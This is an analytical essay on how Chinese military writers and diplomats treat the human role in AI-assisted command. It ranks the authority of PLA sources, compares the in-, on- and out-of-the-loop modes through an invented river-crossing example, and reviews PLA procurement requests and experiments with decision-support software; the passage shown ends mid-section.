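# Chinese military writing and diplomacy on the human role in AI-assisted command

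## The texts, who writes them and the terms they use

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, is bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into military command, which includes gathering information, judging a situation, making plans and giving orders. Two bodies of Chinese writing discuss what remains for people to do. PLA officers and researchers write for one another in newspapers, textbooks and journals, and most of them want software to process information and draft options while a human commander decides. Chinese diplomats write for other governments, chiefly at the United Nations, and say that weapons must stay under human control. The two positions sound alike, but they come from different institutions and mostly concern different machines, so a statement in one body of writing is poor evidence about the other.

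### Who speaks for China

The PLA answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Any binding rule on how commanders may use AI would have to come from the commission. It has had seven seats since 2017, but Lim reports in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026) that a series of purges has left only two members: Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. ABC News reports in *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) that the party raised "the only remaining general" on the commission to its Politburo in late October 2026, so the other five seats were evidently still empty.

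PLA Daily is the commission's official newspaper. The National Defense University teaches senior officers and publishes *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook on planning and conducting war. The Academy of Military Science, the PLA's highest military research institute, publishes the journal *China Military Science*. The National University of Defense Technology trains the PLA's engineers and does much of its technical research. The Ministry of National Defense answers journalists' questions and the Foreign Ministry presents China's position at the UN, but neither ministry commands troops.

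### How much weight each text can bear

Foreign specialists on the PLA sort its publications by authority. Wuthnow and Fravel (2022), in *China's Military Strategy for a 'New Era'*, use two grades. Authoritative texts speak for the PLA or the party: white papers, statements by defence spokespersons, party documents. Texts that are "authoritative but not definitive" come from PLA organisations, or from individuals inside the PLA who probably know the policy. Extended down to newspaper essays and laboratory work, and applied to AI and command, the scheme gives roughly this order:

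| Kind of text | Who issues it | What it can show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orders, regulations, strategic guidelines | Central Military Commission | What the troops must do, if the text is public |
| White papers, spokespersons' statements, papers for the UN | The government and its ministries | The position China defends in public |
| Textbooks such as *Science of Military Strategy* (2020) | National Defense University | What senior officers learn |
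| Articles in *China Military Science* | Academy of Military Science | What specialists close to policy are working out |
| Signed essays in PLA Daily | Individual authors, with the institution's approval | Which views the PLA allows into print |
| Engineering papers | National University of Defense Technology and others | What researchers are trying to build or to prevent |

Outsiders rarely see the texts in the top row. China has never openly published the content of its military strategic guidelines when they change. To find out what changed in 2019, Wuthnow and Fravel had to check whether the vocabulary associated with each part of a guideline shifted in other publications after January of that year. Only the strategy's name had changed, and they concluded that the new strategy was largely the same as the old one.

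In January 2026 Xi signed an order issuing binding regulations on "military theory work". The state news agency's *Xi signs order to promulgate regulations on military theory work* (Xinhua, 2026) summarised them in a few paragraphs, but the PLA has not released the full text. Tang (2026), in *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare*, pieced together their substance from that summary, a spokesperson's explanation and a series of PLA Daily articles. The regulations also matter for the lower rows, because military theory in the PLA's sense feeds into operational concepts and doctrine. Since March 2026 the commission has required units to send their theoretical needs up the chain of command and researchers to submit their results for evaluation. An essay on AI and command may therefore be an early version of doctrine, but it may equally be a proposal that is never adopted,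 and a reader outside the system usually cannot tell which.

Official statements are easier to read but harder to apply. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that on 11 March 2026 the Defence Ministry's spokesperson Jiang Bin said all relevant weapon systems must be under human control. This is as authoritative as public statements on the subject get, but Jiang was answering a question about American use of AI against Venezuela and Iran, and he did not describe any Chinese procedure. Metcalf's *The PRC considers military AI ethics* (2022) adopts another scholar's verdict that China's papers for the UN are "more aspirational than actionable" and reveal little about how the PLA itself sees the matter.

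A PLA book's title page helps show whether the book is authoritative. Mattis, in *Observations on PLA Studies*, passes on a rule of thumb from the American research organisation CNA that an authoritative book is likely to have principal editors and an editorial committee instead of individually named authors, and that the relevant departments will have coordinated on it. *Science of Military Strategy* is the usual example of an authoritative book. China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA’s Latest Strategy Textbook* describes it as a core text for senior officers and finds new material on AI in the 2020 revision. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, treats that edition as a turn in doctrine, which probably claims too much. A university textbook is good evidence of what colonels and generals study, but it does not bind a headquarters the way an order does.

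PLA Daily supplies most of the material on AI and command, and publishes nothing without institutional authorisation. Lim searched more than 145,000 of its articles from 2018 to mid-2026 and counted those that explicitly left the final decision, or responsibility for it, with a human commander. There were 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Lim reads the repetition as evidence of institutional commitment, not of sincerity, and that seems right. But much of the increase reflects the newspaper's growing coverage of AI. Its articles on AI of any kind rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, so the share that affirmed the commander's authority rose only from just under 5 per cent to about 6. The counts also rely on keywords, which can identify a phrase but not the argument around it.

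Authorised texts may also discuss questions that the PLA has not settled. Metcalf describes a 2021 column in which two writers debated whether unmanned systems would take the leading role in future wars. Liang expected them to carry out nearly all combat operations eventually, while Hong answered that people must keep the "right to fire". The editors printed both views and left the question open. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, found a similar range of views in 52 articles from 2017 to 2020, more than two thirds of them from PLA Daily. Most writers kept humans in charge, but a minority thought that machines would in time replace them completely. Pollpeter and Kerrigan warn that the articles may represent neither official policy nor the technology that the PLA is developing.

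Engineering papers are the most concrete texts but have the least standing as policy. They can also express concerns indirectly. Metcalf points out that a PLA researcher worried about accountability will often summarise what Western scholars have written about it, since recommending a policy is the party's prerogative. In a 2021 article on autonomous weapons, two scientists at the National University of Defense Technology cited only foreign publications but reached their own conclusion that the best current weapon system combines humans and machines.

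Purchasing documents are not included in the ranking because nobody writes them to state a view. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, which show what the PLA wants to acquire. Neither a request for software nor any text in the table shows whether a commander examines a program's recommendation or simply signs it.

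### Whether China has published a directive

As far as open sources show, China has published no military directive on human judgment in AI-assisted decisions. In 2022, Metcalf looked for an official PLA policy on the ethics of military AI and found none in public, although there was plenty of Chinese research on the subject. Lim, writing in August 2026, still had to reconstruct the PLA's position from newspaper articles. Published statutes are much more general. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* cites a provision of Chinese law that affirms the duty to observe international treaties, which covers China's commitments under the law of armed conflict.

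An internal rule may well exist. The PLA treats its specific plans for new technology as state secrets, and the cases of the strategic guidelines and the theory regulations show that public silence is weak evidence that no rule exists. The silence fits poorly with an official Chinese statement, quoted in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, that China will "maintain policy transparency" as it develops military AI.

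Outsiders cannot check claims about a Chinese rule against its text, as they can with the US Defense Department's published Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, could show from the text that the directive does not require a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often say it does.

### From informatized to intelligentized warfare

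Chinese military writers divide modern war into stages. In mechanized warfare, as Pollpeter and Kerrigan summarise the scheme, machines replaced human strength, and the range, mobility and destructive power of ships, tanks and aircraft mattered most. Informatized warfare, from the 1990s on, emphasised joining those platforms into a network, collecting information and denying it to the enemy. Intelligentized warfare is the next stage, in which AI shapes sensing, command and weapons. Xi told the party congress of October 2017 that the PLA would speed up its "military intelligentization", and the literature grew after that. The stages overlap. In late 2020 the Defence Ministry considered mechanization basically achieved and informatization well advanced, but not finished. PLA researchers had no agreed definition of the new stage, but they agreed that it needs data, algorithms and computing power.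 The new stage directly affects command because AI is supposed to take over some of the functions that people used to perform, whereas information systems assisted them. Chinese writers discuss which functions those should be under the term "human-machine hybrid intelligence", the combination of human and machine reasoning in one decision process.

Wang, Lathrop and colleagues write in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the aim had become a top priority for Xi by 2026. They reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers and concluded that the PLA intends to use AI mainly to strengthen its kill chains, the steps from finding a target to striking it.

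### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. Chinese writers have adopted three English phrases to describe a person's role in it.

- **Human in the loop:** a person must approve each action. A drone's crew sees a vehicle on the screen, and no missile leaves the aircraft until one of them fires it.
- **Human on the loop:** the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A ship's defensive gun, switched to automatic, shoots at incoming missiles, and an officer at the console can order it to stop.
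- **Human out of the loop:** a person starts the system and has no part after that. An anti-radar drone, once launched, searches an area for radar signals and dives on the source, with nobody to approve the target or call off the attack.

PLA writers tend to arrange the three as a progression. *The China AI and Autonomy Report*, a CNA newsletter, summarises a PLA Daily article whose author regards the human in the loop as an intermediate stage and expects technology to push militaries towards the human on the loop. Lim finds the same sequence in the newspaper generally, with commanders delegating limited autonomy and keeping the authority to intervene. Taken literally, the last stage would leave commanders no means of intervening, but the articles do not seem to use the term so strictly. A PLA author who writes that the commander decides may therefore mean that the commander sets the task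 and can stop it, not that he approves every shot. This reading is consistent with the views of most of the writers Pollpeter and Kerrigan surveyed, who wanted people firmly in command at the strategic level, with only limited control over machines at the tactical level.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system gathers information, predicts outcomes or proposes plans for a person who decides. It might compare three routes for a brigade or rank possible targets, but it does not fire anything. Under the US Defense Department's definition, which Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic quotes in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose its targets and attack them with no more help from a person after someone has switched it on. Diplomats use the term lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS, but disagree on its exact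 definition.

The formal distinction between autonomous weapons and decision-support programs is clear. A program that ranks targets for an officer falls outside the American definition of an autonomous weapon, however heavily the officer relies on it, because a person still gives the order. A rule on autonomous weapons would therefore not cover it. The PLA's writing on command is mostly about programs of this kind, while China's papers for the UN are mostly about weapons.

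There are exceptions on both sides. The National University of Defense Technology article dealt with weapons, and Jiang's statement of March 2026 covered both subjects. Jiang called for human control of weapon systems and objected to letting AI "excessively affect war decisions", but did not say how much influence would be excessive. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch #18*, compare the statement with PLA commentary from the same weeks, in which authors praised AI for speeding up a commander's decisions and warned against relying on it too much. Morris, Gao and Cheng call Beijing's criticism of the United States hypocritical. The charge would be stronger if China had published a standard that its own forces could be shown to break.

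### The UN forum and its consensus rule

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose separate protocols restrict particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. Talks on autonomous weapons began there in 2014 and have continued since 2017 in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Despite its name, the group consists of state delegations, not independent scientists. It drafts possible rules and reports to the treaty's members, who alone can decide to negotiate a new protocol. Any new protocol would bind only the states that accept it.

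Both bodies work by consensus rather than majority vote. The chair looks for wording to which no delegation objects, so any state can in effect veto a text by objecting firmly. Drafts therefore tend towards what the most reluctant governments will accept. In 2025 the group was still refining a "rolling text", a draft that the chair revises between rounds. Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* describes serious divisions between states that want broad prohibitions, states that would rely on existing humanitarian law and a growing number that would ban some systems and regulate the rest.

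China has consistently named the CCW as the proper place for talks on autonomous weapons, and has set out its views primarily in statements to the CCW's expert group. The CCW's consensus rule gives China a reason to prefer it, because no majority can impose a definition or a ban on China there, and a delegation can endorse human control in general terms for years before anyone has to agree on what that requires.

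## How Chinese military writers divide command work between people and machines

PLA writers on AI and command usually start by comparing abilities. They say computers process large volumes of data quickly without tiring, while people understand context, weigh values and think of things nobody has tried. They conclude that a good command system should give each the work it does better and let the two exchange results, which is the core of human-machine hybrid intelligence. Zhang and Meng (2026), in *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革* ("Understanding the Change in Ways of Thinking in Intelligentized War"), a PLA Daily essay of 24 November, summarize this division as "human brain qualitative, machine quantitative" (人脑定性、机器定量). PLA Daily's *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026) ("How Command Skill Can Meet the Challenge of Algorithms"), from 3 December, also gives people final responsibility.

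The formula leaves practical questions open, such as who discards a doubtful report, who chooses among the plans, and who may change the chosen plan.

### The idea and its names

Kania (2025), in *Command Confrontation*, traces the PLA's work on computerised command, or "command automation", to 1973, when Premier Zhou Enlai decided on a pilot project in the missile force. The idea that a machine might share in the commander's reasoning took hold in 2016, after the program AlphaGo beat leading human players at Go. That July, Guo Ruobing and Si Guangya wrote in *China Military Science* about the challenges intelligent machines would pose for command, and in August the Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department called for AI in the joint command system. Liu Guozhi, who then ran the commission's science and technology arm, predicted that the highest form of future intelligence would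 combine human and machine. The government's national AI plan of July 2017 listed support for command decisions among the technology's uses.

The concept's civilian history is longer. *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, cites J. C. R. Licklider's 1960 American paper on "man-computer symbiosis". It also cites Qian Xuesen, the founder of China's missile programme, on engineering people, machines and their environment as one system, and the computer scientist Zheng Nanning on "hybrid-augmented intelligence". The PLA did not invent the concept, and a Western cockpit designer would recognise most of it.

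Chinese military writers have not settled on terms for dividing command work between people and machines. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, a study drawn largely from PLA Daily, counted three expressions for shared decision-making alone. Iida took the inconsistent terms as a sign that the writers had not agreed on the concept.

| Chinese term | English rendering | Who uses it |
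| --- | --- | --- |
| 人机混合 | human-machine hybrid, or composite | Liu Guozhi, in Kania's account |
| 人机融合智能 | human-machine fusion intelligence | Li and colleagues |
| 人机融合体 | human-machine fused body | Zhang and Meng |
| 协同智能 | collaborative intelligence | Ren Zehua and Jing Bing, in Iida's account |
| 人机共同决策 | human-machine joint decision-making | PLA commentators, in Iida's account |
| 人机混合决定 | human-machine mixed decisions | PLA commentators, in Iida's account |
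| 指挥大脑 | command brain | Xu Chunlei and colleagues, in Iida's account |

Some of these terms imply a larger role for machines than others. Xu Chunlei and two co-authors wrote in 2020 that existing command software was an external tool of the human brain, whereas the future "command brain" would be an extension of it, with person and machine deciding jointly. That is much more ambitious than a program that drafts a plan for an officer to sign. But an author's choice of term is a poor guide to how much he wants to automate. Zhang and Meng write of a "fused body" but describe an ordinary division of labour.

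### From sensing to adjustment

Command is a cycle of gathering information, judging the situation, drawing up options, choosing one, issuing orders and adjusting to what happens. No single text discussed here assigns every step to people or machines, so this account combines several authors, who might not agree with one another. A main source is *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi 2025). Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, read all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023. Of these, 132 dealt with intelligentization, and 40 pointed to military decision-making as a use for AI, more than pointed to any other use, including unmanned weapons.

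Satellites, radars, drones, undersea sensors and the open internet supply more information than any staff can read. Zhang and Meng compare the commander of earlier wars to someone doing a jigsaw with pieces missing, whereas today's commander has too many. They would have algorithms grade incoming reports for reliability and freshness, look for links and anomalies, and screen out the rest. The commander would then receive a ranked intelligence product instead of raw data. They assign the commander no task at this step. This hands over more control than it seems to, because whoever sets the filter also decides what the commander will never see.

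In assessment, Zhang and Meng expect software to correlate data from the electromagnetic spectrum and computer networks within seconds, and to find patterns that no analyst would notice. One of their examples is working out an opposing commander's personal habits from a mass of intercepted communications. The software produces a constantly updated picture, a "battlefield film", and a probability for each action the enemy might take. The commander has to judge what the picture means and position forces for a range of possibilities instead of relying on one forecast. Officers who learned to predict the enemy's plan must now learn to work with probabilities, such as a 30 per cent chance of one attack and a 20 per cent chance of another.

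Li and colleagues include a more concrete design for this step, by Wang Yuhu and Liu Wei. Their model takes in battlefield intelligence, rules supplied by experts and a map of the surroundings, and returns recommendations and structured statements about the situation. It has to be tuned beforehand to the individual decision-maker's preferences. Person and machine also work together less efficiently during sudden events, when a commander would most want the help.

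The commander and the software develop options together. The commander gives guidance, and the software lists possible plans with the odds and cost of each. Takagi found articles in which AI also predicts how well the commander's preferred action would work and proposes changes to the parts that look risky or weak. Zhang and Meng go further and want the commander to enter a first hunch, which the system tests against its data. The answer may contradict the hunch entirely or contain a plan the commander had never considered. This exchange comes closest to hybrid intelligence of anything in these texts, because in the other steps one party mostly finishes its work before passing it on.

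Most authors leave the choice of plan to the commander. Zhang and Meng are less explicit. They write that one should select the most adaptable plan, but the Chinese sentence has no subject, which leaves unclear who selects. Elsewhere in their essay, the commander places the forces. Because the best plan keeps changing in a fast battle, they recommend choosing a satisfactory plan that will survive surprises rather than searching for the best one. Dong Jianmin, whom Iida summarises, wants a support system that prompts the commander to decide on the basis of the latest analysis, so the machine would influence when the commander decides.

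The texts cover orders in less detail. In larger operations, Yuan Yun and two colleagues at the Academy of Military Science would let AI take over part of the work of turning a plan into tasks for particular units at particular hours. Dong thinks that the vertical chain from high command to the troops will stop working altogether. Zhang and Meng describe soldiers, drones and command centres as a network of nodes that observe and judge without waiting for instructions. If the enemy destroys a headquarters, the remaining nodes share information and keep a basic cycle going. Zhang and Meng present this as resilience, but it also means that units would have to act on judgments the commander never approved. Their essay does not discuss what limits the commander should set in advance.

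In the adjustment stage, results feed back into the start of the process. The software tracks the condition of each unit and weapon, forecasts how the fight will develop and suggests moving forces. In Zhang and Meng's account, it also automatically revises the basis of its judgment when new facts refute one of its conclusions. A recommendation at noon could therefore rest on different assumptions from one at eleven. The commander would need to know that to compare them, but Zhang and Meng do not mention notifying the commander.

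Much of this matches the PLA's complaints about its officers. Since 2015 its leaders have spoken of the "five incapables": some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no article among their 52 that recommended AI to make up for these deficiencies, although software that assesses, plans and adjusts looks like an obvious remedy. Officers may be reluctant to write in the army's newspaper that their colleagues need such help.

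### Three modes and the conditions for each

The cycle shows who does what but not who leads, a question Li and colleagues address by distinguishing three modes of decision. Their review, published in an engineering journal, covers medicine and driving as well as war, and the eight military systems it lists are all foreign. Several of its ten authors have also published on aircraft-carrier flight decks. The review is best read as a catalogue of what engineers could offer a command system.

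| Mode | Conditions said to suit it | The person's part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-led (人类主导型) | High uncertainty and an open-ended problem, as in strategy | Poses the problem, sets the aim and scope, and works out a plan in stages with the machine's help |
| Machine-led (机器主导型) | Low uncertainty, few outside influences and a fairly fixed procedure, as in production scheduling | Steps in when a case becomes complicated |
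| Collaborative (人机协同型) | Strengths that complement each other, as in traffic planning, where theory is good but the future uncertain | Works with the machine as an equal |

These modes only roughly match the categories of a human in, on or out of the loop. The human-led mode puts a person in the loop, with the final decision and the responsibility. In the machine-led mode, a person still steps in when needed, whereas Li and colleagues define a person out of the loop as a spectator who cannot intervene. They also give a human on the loop equal decision rights with the machine, which is an odd definition, since a supervisor who can stop the system has authority over it.

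In the review, Li and colleagues also expect the combination of human and machine to make decisions traceable and to clarify who is accountable. That is plausible when a person leads. It is less plausible when the two are equal, because something has to break the tie when they disagree, and whatever breaks it is in charge.

### A brigade at a river

An invented example shows how much the choice of mode matters. A brigade must take a town on the far bank of a river before dawn, and it can cross by a bridge or a ford. The planning software estimates that an attack over the bridge has a 70 per cent chance of success if the bridge stands and 30 per cent if the enemy blows it up. It estimates a 55 per cent chance for an attack by the ford, whether or not the bridge stands.

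Let p be the probability that the bridge stands. The attack over the bridge then succeeds with probability 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p, which is higher than the ford's 55 per cent whenever p is above 0.625. Aerial photographs show no explosives, so the software sets p at 0.7, which gives the attack over the bridge a 58 per cent chance of success.

In the human-led mode, the commander frames the question and treats the 58 as one piece of advice. A commander who has fought this enemy before and suspects hidden charges might put p at 0.5, which lowers the bridge's score to 50 per cent, and choose the ford. Even without that suspicion, Zhang and Meng's advice also favours the ford, because it scores only slightly lower on the software's figures and does not depend on a guess about explosives.

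The collaborative mode would take longer. The commander enters the suspicion that the bridge is mined, and the software looks up how often this enemy has mined bridges without leaving visible traces. It suggests sending a small drone underneath. It also proposes, unrequested, a feint at the bridge to draw off the defenders while the main force uses the ford. The commander likes the feint but knows that the battalion meant for it is exhausted, which isn't in any database. The resulting plan combines contributions from the commander and the software.

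Machine-led decisions suit another part of the night's work, which is getting three hundred vehicles to the river on two roads, in the right order and with fuel. The procedure is well known and the uncertainties are small, so the software writes the timetable and reroutes the column around a broken-down truck. An officer steps in only if, say, ambulances suddenly need the road. If the software also chose the crossing this way, it would send the whole brigade over the bridge because that option was ahead by three percentage points.

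If the bank at the ford gives way and the estimate for that crossing falls to 40 per cent, software under human leadership reports the change and waits. In the collaborative mode, it proposes sending the second battalion to the bridge, and the commander replies with what the leading company has seen there. A machine-led system diverts the battalion and informs the commander afterwards, which saves perhaps ten minutes but commits several hundred people to a bridge the commander believed was mined.

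One brigade might thus use all three modes within a few hours, even for the same decision, and a person or a machine has to switch between them. Li and colleagues list the dynamic allocation of tasks as a problem for future research, so their review does not include a finished method for switching.

### A path towards decisions by AI

Some PLA writers see the division of labour as temporary, and Takagi reports a projected shift in three phases. In the first, AI improves the quality of human decisions. Officers train a language model on the history of war, and during mission analysis the commander asks it which past wars resemble the present one. In the second, AI is used throughout planning. The commander supplies guidance, and the model writes the reconnaissance plan, the fire plan and eventually the complete operational plan. In the third, AI is used in everything from planning to combat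 and dominates decisions on the battlefield.

For the brigade at the river, that would mean first asking the software about earlier river crossings, then giving it a paragraph of instructions and receiving a finished crossing plan, and finally watching it move the battalions. The last step changes the commander's position most, because until then a person can read the plan before anyone acts on it. Once the software moves the battalions itself, the commander can at most supervise, by setting the aim in advance and perhaps interrupting.

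The optimists in PLA Daily think AI will probably become able to do commanders' work. They noted that a model had outscored 90 per cent of candidates in the American bar examination and 99 per cent in a biology olympiad, and inferred that AI could well surpass most commanders. They also cited AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned by playing itself rather than from human games, and argued that AI could learn to predict wars without studying human experience. The analogy with Go is the weaker argument. Go has fixed rules and both players see the whole board, so AI can learn the real game from millions of practice games, whereas millions of simulated wars teach it how the simulator behaves. Examination results are better evidence of general ability, and models have improved enormously since 2023, but examination questions have set answers, unlike decisions made against an enemy.

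Other writers in the same newspaper disagreed. One objection was that a system would need a quantum computer to relearn at the pace of a battle, within minutes or seconds. Some also held that AI would approach human intelligence without surpassing it until a "technological singularity", a point at which machine progress outpaces human understanding. The optimists replied to all arguments from present limits that, with enough data and a large enough model, quantitative change may turn into qualitative change and produce abilities that nobody designed. That is a familiar principle of Marxist dialectics, which makes the argument respectable in the PLA, where opponents of full automation also appeal to Marx and Mao.

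Two articles in *China Military Science* updated the argument in August 2026, and they carry more weight than newspaper essays would. *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* ("Chinese Military Confirms the Leading Role of AI in Future Wars") (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian version of Bloomberg's report, summarises both. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the Army Engineering University, which specialises in communications and the command of land forces, wants the PLA to collect huge amounts of combat data, display the situation in real time, use algorithms to produce optimal plans, and use AI to automate decision-making in real time.

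In the other article, scientists at the same university and the National University of Defense Technology proposed strengthening joint decisions by people and machines, with algorithms and big data helping commanders to process information and work out plans. This belongs to the second phase of Takagi's path, or earlier. Zhu's automation of decisions sounds like the third phase, but the phrase was translated from Chinese into English and then into Ukrainian, and it may refer only to routine decisions. It would therefore be rash to conclude that Zhu wants to replace the commander.

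Zhu's "optimal plans" also fit poorly with the essay that Zhang and Meng published three months later, which argues for satisfactory ones. The difference matters because a commander needs a good excuse to reject a plan labelled optimal, but is encouraged to choose when given a list of adequate plans.

The Army Engineering University also contributes to the technical work. Kania cites a 2024 paper in which researchers from the university and from both of the PLA's large military universities designed a command process around several language-model agents working in nested loops. With such designs, the second phase would require engineering and testing but no theory of machine commanders.

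### How much to automate

Yuan Yun and the two colleagues mentioned above gave a fuller answer than most in 2019, dividing command by level. They argued that AI should have command authority over tactical decisions, such as selecting a target and permitting an attack, in air, missile and network defence, because it reacts much faster than people. In campaigns, the larger operations made up of many battles, it could take over part of the planning, task assignment, target selection and resource allocation. At the strategic level it should only assist. People would keep control of personnel, when fighting starts and ends, and weapons that can kill on a large scale.

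They made an exception for tactical actions that are politically sensitive, have a special objective or take place in a complex environment, which people should command directly. Read broadly, this exception would return to people most of the command that the rule gives to machines, since nearly every fight on land happens in a complex environment. The brigade's attack on a town would qualify, but using an interceptor over the open sea might not, and they were thinking mainly of air and missile defence.

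Other writers divided the work differently. One in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample wanted commanders at all levels to make decisions and issue combat orders themselves, and called total machine autonomy a disaster for the whole human race. Two others would have people choose the targets, assign the missions and define success, then let the weapons carry out reconnaissance, strike and assess the damage on their own. In a third version, people influence the weapons only through software, data and goals. All of these writers could say that humans remain in command, but they differ over whether a commander approves an attack, a mission or a computer program.

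In January 2019, Li Minghai of the National Defense University described human-machine decisions much as other writers do, with people responsible for the artistry and machines for the calculation. He also predicted "neural network decisions", in which AI would become self-aware and make strategic choices with no human involvement. Iida presents this view as one end of the debate. Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite one writer who foresees people serving the machine's decisions and another who expects deep neural networks to take people out of the loop, but both references are to the same article by Li. A reader combining the two studies could easily count Li as three different writers. Others also believed in full automation, but there were probably fewer of them than the secondary literature suggests.

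Part of the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve. Iida noticed that writers who expect AI to match or surpass human intelligence soon also expect a wholly new kind of war, while those who expect slow progress see AI as an aid to the existing kind. Much of the writing that these studies cover predates large language models. AI's progress since then has made some of the forecasts that looked wild in 2019 more plausible, but it does not settle whether a general should hand over a decision that a machine could make.

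The writers also differ on which tasks are fit for automation. Li and colleagues sort decisions by uncertainty and would let the machine lead where little is in doubt. Yuan and his colleagues sort largely by speed and would let it lead where people react too slowly. Under either test, automating a convoy timetable does little harm, because the timetable is predictable and a person has time to check it. The tests give conflicting answers for a missile attack full of decoys. The defenders have seconds to respond, which is a reason to use the machine, but they cannot tell real missiles from false ones, which is a reason to use a person. None of these authors explains how to settle such cases, where automation would matter most.

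Kania finds the PLA's approach fairly pragmatic. She writes that Chinese authors looked for whatever would bring an operational advantage and were less inclined to treat traditional human control as an absolute requirement than participants in American and NATO discussions of the same years. That fits the formula about brains and machines. If each does the work it does better, the human share has to shrink as machines improve, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan concluded that the degree of control most writers wanted may depend on technical progress. Authors who want commanders to keep their authority therefore need to justify it by something other than commanders' ability to outperform software.

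## Decision-support systems in Chinese procurement and experiments

PLA procurement documents and research papers describe specific systems, so they show which parts of command work the PLA is trying to automate. The PLA has asked companies for software that forecasts crises, combines sensor data and tracks targets. Its researchers have also built a program that sorts battlefield reports as a staff officer would, and another that commands whole campaigns in a simulation. The human role differs among these systems, and there is little evidence that any of them has reached ordinary units.

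### What the PLA asked companies to build

Probasco and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals, which invite companies to bid on a product or research task, that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to find the requests in a larger set of purchasing documents, translated them with a language model, and read a large subset by hand, referring back to the Chinese text. "AI-related" included virtual reality, smart manufacturing and data management, so only some of the requests concern command. The team gives no count by task, because many requests were vague or covered several tasks. The requests are therefore evidence that the PLA asked for a function, but not of how much it wanted that function compared with others.

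The requests for decision support range from world politics to the control of individual aircraft. The table's last column is inferred from each function, because the passages CSET quotes rarely mention an operator.

| Function requested | What the software would do | What it seems to leave to people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting | Gather news, social-media and business data and predict unrest, political tension or natural disasters | Judging what a forecast means and whether to act on it |
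| Operational planning | Help commanders with "programmatic planning" in response to major events | Choosing and approving a plan |
| Coordinating aircraft | Control more than 80 airborne systems at once over more than 200 miles | Setting tasks and limits, since nobody could steer 80 aircraft one by one |
| Defending networks | Collect data on network activity and act against a weakness it discovers | Supervising, and perhaps only afterwards |

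The first two rows fit the division of labour that most PLA authors describe, but the last two go beyond it. Another request, for a system to coordinate autonomous platforms, includes the phrase "human or agent scheduling", which apparently means either a person or a program could assign the tasks.

The human role matters most in targeting. American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing its location and identity, tracking it, selecting a weapon and the timing, engaging, and assessing the damage. Most of the targeting requests in the CSET study concern the first three steps, and a few concern the last. None cover the two steps in which somebody decides to fire, but this doesn't show that the PLA reserves those steps for people. Probasco and colleagues set aside most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles and found none for major weapons systems, so their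 sample would mostly exclude software that chooses or fires weapons.

Some PLA requests also put AI inside the weapon, to improve torpedo homing and help missiles tell a target from background clutter. An officer might approve each launch but have no say in what the missile picks out as a target at the end of its flight. The CSET team warns that some of the space requests for "target detection" (目标检测) may refer only to finding objects in an image, since the Chinese term is also the ordinary engineering term for that task.

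Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. Probasco and colleagues infer that many were for trials or prototypes and that the PLA expected little of any single one. The requests were also meant to attract firms outside the traditional defence industry, so the sample is weak evidence of what the state arms conglomerates build. It also contains no classified work. A request shows that a military office was ready to pay for a function, but not that a company delivered a working product or that a unit adopted it, and CSET did not try to measure adoption. Other researchers cannot easily check the findings because the documents have gone offline and CSET shares its sources only when asked.

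A more recent document gives a similar picture of the research behind such products. In September 2026, a national laboratory for big data and decision-making (大数据与决策国家级重点实验室) invited proposals on twelve topics in its *2026 年度开放基金指南* (2026) ("Guide to the 2026 Open Fund"), published on the National University of Defense Technology's website. One topic covers plan generation by several cooperating AI agents, together with trustworthy joint decisions. Another is a structured vocabulary, or ontology, for command decisions, which would let programs relate units, places and orders to one another. The first eight topics all concern labelling, merging, managing or analysing data, which has to come before automatic planning. The laboratory evidently still regards automatic planning as a research problem.

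### A language model as staff officer

The two experiments that have drawn most of the foreign attention both appeared in *Command Control & Simulation*, a journal that belongs to a research institute of China's state shipbuilder. Both became known abroad largely through the *South China Morning Post*, whose reading of an earlier paper in the journal was disputed. In January 2024 the newspaper reported from that paper that a military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models, and shares in the technology company Baidu fell 11.5 per cent in Hong Kong on the next trading day. The newsletter Pekingnology argued in *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* that the paper showed no link between Baidu and the PLA.

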